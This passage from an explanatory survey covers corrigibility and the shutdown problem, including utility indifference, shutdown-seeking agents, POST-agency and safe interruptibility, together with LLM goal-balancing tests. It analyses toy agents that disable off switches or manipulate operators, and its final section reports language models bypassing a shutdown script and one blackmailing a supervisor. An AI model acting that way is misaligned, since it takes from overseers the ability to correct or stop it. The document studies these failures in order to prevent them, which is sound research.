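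| Two harvests without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku | divides the 10 units fairly evenly | from step 11, harvests only A | 1,076 of A and 154 of B |
| Two harvests with the hint, GPT-4o mini | starts with 5 units of each | from step 6, harvests only B | 125 of A and 1,105 of B |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to a runaway optimiser and suggest that the models may fall back on maximising without limit. The amounts consumed fit that description, but a program that maximised its reward would have stopped eating, because the rewards fell as a level moved further from its target and were visible to the model.

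Another of their explanations seems more likely, at least for the run in which consumption rose by 5 at a time. Language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, as they did in the goal-drift tests by Arike and colleagues, and "15, 20, 25" is an easy pattern to continue. A later version of *BioBlue* also favours this explanation in its abstract, but leaves open why the failures occur only when there is more than one objective.

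*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* presents selected runs and no overall scores, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were. In some trials the models succeeded to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta defend looking at individual runs because averages hide the pattern. The failures start at different steps, and if one run neglects objective A and another neglects objective B, their average looks balanced. This is a good reason to show individual runs, but counting the failed runs would also have avoided the problem.

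In a version of *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* from November 2025, Pihlakas reports results for agents that move around a small grid to find food and drink. Each test run lasted 400 steps. These are average scores on maps that changed from run to run:

| Agent | Food without a limit | Food within limits | Food and drink within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |
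| Q-learning with a simple neural network | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |

The learning agent and the language model matched the hand-written rules when more food was always better. When too much food was harmful, they did about as badly as an agent that moved at random. Two other learning algorithms did no better. Using the same map throughout training and testing raised the Q-learning agent's score on the food task, but only to −72.91.

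The hand-written rules show that the tasks are solvable, so the low scores come from how the other agents learned or chose their actions. The scores don't distinguish between eating too much and eating too little. The learning agents had about a million steps of training in each of 100 trials, while GPT-4o mini had one trial per task, with one run to learn from and one test run. Both language models in these experiments are far behind those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail.

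## Shutdown and correction

People who find that an agent has the wrong goal can usually switch it off and change the goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to keep this possible when the agent is capable enough to interfere. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
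- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures such as off switches when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds other agents or rewrites itself.

The *shutdown problem* is a small model of this. The programmers have a shutdown button and have written a utility function U_N, which may contain mistakes, for the agent's normal work. They need a new utility function under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and builds other agents only if those agents also obey the button. In every other respect the agent should maximise U_N.

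A simple agent is easy to shut down because it can't interfere with its shutdown button. Shutdown becomes harder once an agent can consider disabling the button or talking the programmers out of pressing it. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalising such behaviour would be enough, since an agent with a reason to stay on would look for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare adding these penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

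### The five-cell robot's off switch

Suppose that at each step someone has a 2% chance of switching the five-cell robot off for good. Before it sets out, the robot can spend one step disabling the switch. The 2% risk still applies during that step, but not afterwards. Every row of the table uses cell 4 as the target, and the discounted scores use γ = 0.9.

| Encoding | Score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it disables the switch | Better choice |
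|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival probability | 0.922 | 0.980 | disable |
| Discounted arrival | 0.605 | 0.579 | leave alone |
| Time at target | 5.13 | 5.79 | disable |
| Step cost, which stops at shutdown (lower is better) | 3.88 | 4.92 | leave alone |

A robot that leaves the switch alone risks shutdown on all four steps to cell 4, so it arrives with probability 0.98⁴ = 0.922. Disabling the switch adds a step but leaves only one risky step. With discounted arrival, the extra step multiplies the reward by 0.9, which outweighs the higher chance of arriving. With time at target, a shutdown after arrival would also stop the reward, so disabling the switch is again better. Under the step cost, the robot is penalized for four steps if it leaves the switch alone and five if it disables it, minus any steps that an early shutdown prevents.

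Whether the robot disables the switch depends on how patient it is, as measured by its discount factor. With discounted arrival, it disables the switch if its discount factor is above 0.98³, or about 0.941. With time at target, the threshold is about 0.847. *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier paper by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, proves more generally that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate its shutdown button.

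The robot with a step cost leaves the switch alone but isn't corrigible, because a shutdown at the start would cost it nothing and so be its best outcome. The designer can prevent this by charging a price D for shutdown. Leaving the switch alone then costs 3.88 + 0.078D on average, and disabling it costs 4.92 + 0.02D:

| Price of shutdown | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| below about 4.2 | would rather be off from the start |
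| between about 4.2 and 18 | goes to cell 4 and leaves the switch alone |
| above about 18 | disables the switch |

If the designer treats shutdown as endless failure, with a penalty of 1 per step forever, the robot disables the switch. Both choices then have an infinite expected penalty, but leaving the switch alone makes shutdown almost four times as likely, so it has the larger expected penalty over any long enough period. With discounting, endless penalties give the same threshold as discounted arrival, so a robot with γ = 0.9 would still leave the switch alone.

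Even in the middle range, the robot leaves the switch alone only because disabling it would take a whole step. At D = 10, the robot loses 4.66 by leaving the switch alone, but it would lose only 4 if it could disable the switch instantly. Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to disable the switch, however easily it could do so.

### Utility indifference

The simplest approach is to give the agent a fixed utility c for shutting down after a press. Suppose the agent expects 10 units from its normal work if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. By giving up 1 of those 10 units, it can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utilities are:

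| Value of c | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation subtracts 0.1 units instead of 1, the range shrinks to about 9.78 to 10.03. The agent's prospects also change as it works. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown gains a reason to prevent shutdown if it then wins the lottery.

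*Utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adjusts the value of shutdown to keep up with these changes. Let U_S be a utility function that rewards shutting down, and let a be the agent's action before anyone has a chance to press the button. The agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses and U_S + f(a) if someone does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected from carrying on. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutdown. Its expected utility is therefore E[U_N | no press, a], whether or not someone presses the button. In the example above, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and either kind of manipulation is worth 9. The agent won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. After a press, f(a) is already fixed, so the agent gets the most utility by shutting down.

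Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as joining two utility functions with a switch that the agent also wants to preserve. Soares and colleagues show that their own formula doesn't achieve this. Suppose the agent writes software for machinery on a building site. Machines that ignore the shutdown button bring 100 units of normal utility, and machines that obey it bring 99.9 because their software takes longer to write. The agent builds machines that ignore the button, even if U_S includes a huge penalty for machines that keep running after a press. The penalty lowers E[U_S | press, a], but f(a) rises by the same amount and fully compensates the agent.

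The formula also gives the agent a reason to "manage the news" by having the button pressed after bad news. In an example by Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after any bad luck, so that people would press the button.

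Soares and colleagues think that reasoning differently about what would happen if the button were not pressed might fix the second failure. The first failure looks harder to fix, because an agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser before the button is pressed can't also use any resources to preserve its ability to shut down. Armstrong's version avoids the first failure, but the agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Armstrong's related result that being indifferent to an event is in a certain sense equivalent to behaving as if the event were certain not to happen.

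Later work has produced both negative and positive results. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that requiring an agent never to sacrifice anything to influence the chance of its shutdown button being pressed, together with one further constraint, leads to circular preferences among four actions for any nontrivial utility function. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent, built partly on indifference, that satisfies six versions of the corrigibility conditions if several assumptions hold, including that the world isn't actively hostile to the agent's safe shutdown. An agent that provably satisfies all six may still lobby its operators for other reasons.

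Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it should be off. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and an operator makes the right decision about it 90% of the time. If the agent thinks the plan is equally likely to be good or bad, going ahead is worth 0 on average and deferring to the operator is worth 4. If the agent is 95% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, so it ignores the operator.

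Soares and colleagues also object that uncertainty doesn't help if the programmers make the agent uncertain about the wrong thing. If they tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it will have an incentive to find out which drugs produce the most, and to resist anyone who tries to stop it from administering them.

### Preferences about the future and about the whole history

The designer of the five-cell robot could also penalise disabling the switch. If the score is the probability of arrival minus the penalty, any penalty above 0.058 makes leaving the switch alone the better choice. The score then depends on what the robot did along the way as well as where it ended up.

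In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes gives a general argument that preferences purely about future states conflict with corrigibility. By a future state, Byrnes means the state of the world after a course of action has finished, usually long after. "The humans will ultimately wind up in control" is a preference about a future state, and a plan that takes power away from people and returns it a century later would satisfy it. "The humans will remain in control" rules out that plan, but no ranking of future states can express this preference.

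Byrnes wants to keep preferences about the future, because an AI needs them to do original research or invent technology. Byrnes proposes an agent that gives each plan two scores and combines them, perhaps as a weighted average. For a corrigible paperclip maker, one score would measure how well the plan fits "there will be lots of paperclips" and the other how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". A plan to stop being corrigible, or to build an agent that isn't, would get a low second score. Byrnes accepts that this agent would make fewer paperclips than one that scored plans only on paperclips.

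One reply is that earlier work already allowed for preferences that aren't limited to future states. In the model by Soares and colleagues, utility depends on the agent's first action, what it then observes and its last action, which together make up the whole history. Armstrong's indifference method also uses rewards defined on histories. Byrnes accepted this correction. It weakens the diagnosis that the problem comes from considering only future states, because utility indifference isn't limited to them and still fails.

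Another reply is that a future state can contain a record of the past. If a logbook lists every event, a preference about the logbook's future contents is also a preference about the history. A flag in the five-cell robot's state could record whether the robot has disabled its switch, like the flag in the planning example with objects B and C. Byrnes answers that an agent that can tamper with the record will do so, and that if it can't, people might as well describe its preferences as being about the history. For the five-cell robot, the flag's reliability therefore matters more than whether the goal is a target state or a condition on the history.

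The most important reply is that corrigibility is about what would happen if people tried to intervene. Suppose a designer ranks histories as follows, from best to worst: nobody presses the button; someone presses it and the agent stops; someone presses it and the agent carries on. The agent can get the best history by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If the designer instead ranks "someone presses it and the agent stops" highest, the agent will try to get someone to press it. The designer wants the agent to stop *if* someone presses the button, but the events in a history where nobody does don't show whether the agent would have stopped. Byrnes agrees that the right concept would involve cause and effect and counterfactuals.

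Byrnes hasn't formalised the proposal, and critics see this as the main difficulty. One critic argues that an agent that must satisfy a recogniser for "the humans remain in control" will look for plans that fool the recogniser. Byrnes replies that the concept would be part of what the agent wants. Someone who wants to save the rainforest would refuse a machine that merely made them believe they had saved it. But two people who want to save the rainforest might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count, and Byrnes regards such unusual cases as an important open problem. Soares and colleagues could find the faults in utility indifference because they had an exact formula, but nobody can yet check Byrnes's agent in the same way.

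Preferences about the history also affect whether one of the theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* applies to an agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains that the theorem assumes the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button. Such an agent tries to prevent or cause a press, depending on whether it prefers what it expects without a press or after one. An agent that cares whether it has interfered with the button violates the assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked.

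### Shutdown as the target state

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. The designers put obstacles between the AI and its off button and remove them when it has done useful work. The robot that is penalized for each step but not for shutting down is a simple agent of this type, and so is an agent with the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied.

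The goal of being shut down also works as a *tripwire*. If designers worry that an AI might learn to hack, they can lock its off button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI learns to do this, it opens the safe and switches itself off, and the designers find out what it can do without anyone coming to harm.

Shutdown has an advantage over most target states because an agent that has shut down can't do anything more, whereas an agent that has made its thousand paperclips may go on checking them forever. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent can hardly be wrong about whether it has shut down, since any agent that is still thinking can be certain that it is still on. The agent might want to overpower people before trying to shut down, in case the attempt fails and they never let it try again. Goldstein and Robinson think an ordinary attempt would be more reliable, because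 people might stop an AI that tried to overpower them. This holds for permanent shutdown, but an agent that wants to shut down only temporarily may set up defences to protect itself while it is off.

The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised, is that such an agent will manipulate people into switching it off. Suppose the five-cell robot is shut down as a reward for delivering a parcel to cell 4, but an operator in cell 1 will also switch it off if it misbehaves. The robot can get itself shut down in three fewer moves by misbehaving in cell 1 than by delivering the parcel. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not useful, because it will shut itself down instead of doing its work.

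Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can change the obstacles each time this happens, and that an AI which shuts down too early has failed safely. For example, the operator could respond to misbehaviour by shutting the AI down slowly, leaving it almost off and with too little computing power to speed up the process. Designers could also use shutdown-seeking AIs only to test their development methods, then give the AIs they release other goals. This would avoid the loss of usefulness, but the released AIs would have no tripwire.

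The replies are reasonable for an AI whose options the designers can foresee, but less convincing for one that can do great damage on its first attempt to get people's attention. An AI rewarded in training for pressing its off button may also come to value the pressing itself, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge this problem, and also that their AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, in which case it would let people switch it off but not correct it.

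### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that has no preference between early and late shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, measured in steps before shutdown, but none between histories of different lengths. In Thornley's definitions, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

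Thornley's agent chooses at random between a short history and a long one, however much better either becomes. An indifferent agent would choose whichever had improved, so the preferences of Thornley's agent violate completeness, one of the conditions in the theorem by Bowling and colleagues, and no single utility function can represent them.

In Thornley's main example, an agent cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to switch it off. Resisting them uses up resources that would have made one paperclip:

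| Choice | Off after one step | Off after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for each length of history. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the history has one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it has two, so the agent always allows it. Thornley calls this property *neutrality*, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. He derives it from the agent's lack of preference between lengths and a further assumption about such cases. For example, if the spin of a wheel decides the flavour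 of a free ice cream, someone who has no preference between the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

The same reasoning applies to the five-cell robot. Suppose it earns a reward for each step in cell 4. When someone switches it off after ten steps, it has spent six steps in cell 4 if it left the switch alone and five if it disabled the switch. For every other history length, leaving the switch alone is at least as good. A neutral robot therefore leaves the switch alone, whatever its discount factor, as long as it thinks every length is possible under both choices. If it were certain that a disabled switch could never work, it would be choosing between histories of different lengths and might disable the switch at random. Thornley argues that a competent agent never rules out a length completely, because if it did, no evidence could change its mind.

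To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues give it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent then earns the most reward by choosing lengths at random. The method has worked for simple reinforcement learning agents.

A neutral agent could still interfere with its own shutdown. It might build a paperclip factory on top of its off button simply because that is the best site. Thornley's remedy is to have several ways of switching it off. The agent might also build other agents that do resist shutdown, but Thornley expects it to copy itself instead, since copying is easy and the copies would be neutral too.

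The choice is harder when the length of the history is evidence about something else. Suppose the agent thinks that if it resists and is still on after one step, it must be very powerful, and so would make 10 paperclips in total instead of 2. Resisting is now worse for the short history (0 paperclips against 1) but better for the long one (10 against 3), so neutrality does not determine whether the agent should resist.

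The agent needs a further rule for such cases anyway, because ordinary investments have the same structure. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn a user $1 now or $3 at the next step. Under Thornley's rule, the agent adds up the expected utilities for the different lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. But if each paperclip counts equally at every length, resisting shutdown scores 0 + 10 = 10 under the same rule and allowing it scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists.

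Thornley answers that staying on after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the agent expects 11 paperclips if it stays on after a feeble attempt to resist, so it prefers a feeble attempt to a serious one. The feeble attempt raises its chance of staying on only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This answer holds if a feeble option is available and the agent reasons this way about it. Designers can also help by making the agent give up more to resist.

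Thorstad objects to technical solutions of this kind because they reduce a model's performance. This could happen to the five-cell robot if its 2% risk came from a staircase instead of an operator, and falling counted as shutdown. A neutral robot wouldn't spend one step putting up a barrier. A designer could avoid this by counting a broken robot's time in its history, so that a fall makes the history worse but not shorter. The agent would then need to tell accidents from shutdowns, which isn't always easy.

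### Safe interruptibility

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the narrower problem of agents that keep learning while operators temporarily take control of them. Such an agent may learn to avoid situations where operators tend to step in. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't change the policy it eventually learns, which should be the best one for a world without interruptions.

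Q-learning has this property under suitable conditions, but a similar algorithm called Sarsa doesn't unless the designer modifies it. Q-learning estimates future reward from the best next action, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an operator forced it.

Suppose an operator sends the five-cell robot back to cell 2 half the time it is in cell 3. With a reward of 1 per step in cell 4 and γ = 0.9, Q-learning still gives moving right from cell 2 its usual value of 8.10, while Sarsa gives it 6.81. If another action in cell 2 were worth 7, the Sarsa robot would take it and avoid the operator, while the Q-learning robot would still move to cell 3.

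The main objection is that this guarantee concerns learning from temporary interruptions, and permanent shutdown raises further questions. In the example with the 2% risk and a reward for each step in cell 4, suppose the learning program records every shutdown as the end of the run. It learns a value of 5.13 for leaving the switch alone and 5.79 for disabling it, so the robot disables the switch. If the program instead updates its estimates as though the run would have continued, as it should after a training time limit, it learns 6.56 for leaving the switch alone and 5.90 for disabling it. The robot then leaves the switch alone because it has learned to act as if nobody will ever use it.

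Such a robot has no reason to keep the switch working either. It wouldn't spend even one step repairing it, so it fails one of the original conditions for corrigibility. The guarantee also gives little assurance about an agent that, like a language model, can work out from a description of its situation that someone is about to switch it off.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Language models sometimes resist shutdown in experiments, but their behaviour depends heavily on their instructions. In the most comprehensive study that Thorstad reviews, models learned partway through a series of problems that a script was about to shut them down. Several of the most capable models often bypassed the script to finish the problems. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown nearly eliminated this behaviour in some of them but not all. In another experiment, a model with access to fictional emails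 tried to blackmail the supervisor who planned to shut it down.

Thorstad finds the first result unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The same is true of the five-cell robot when its score is the probability of arrival. Thorstad also points out that the study used a single task with nothing serious at stake, so it is weak evidence about what a model would do if carrying on would cause a catastrophe. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current behaviour.

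It is also hard to tell from such a test whether a model has a reason to stay on or has misread which instruction takes priority. Changing the instructions can help separate the two. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. A model trying to preserve itself would have had more reason to resist after that explanation, so misunderstanding seems to explain the three models' behavior better.
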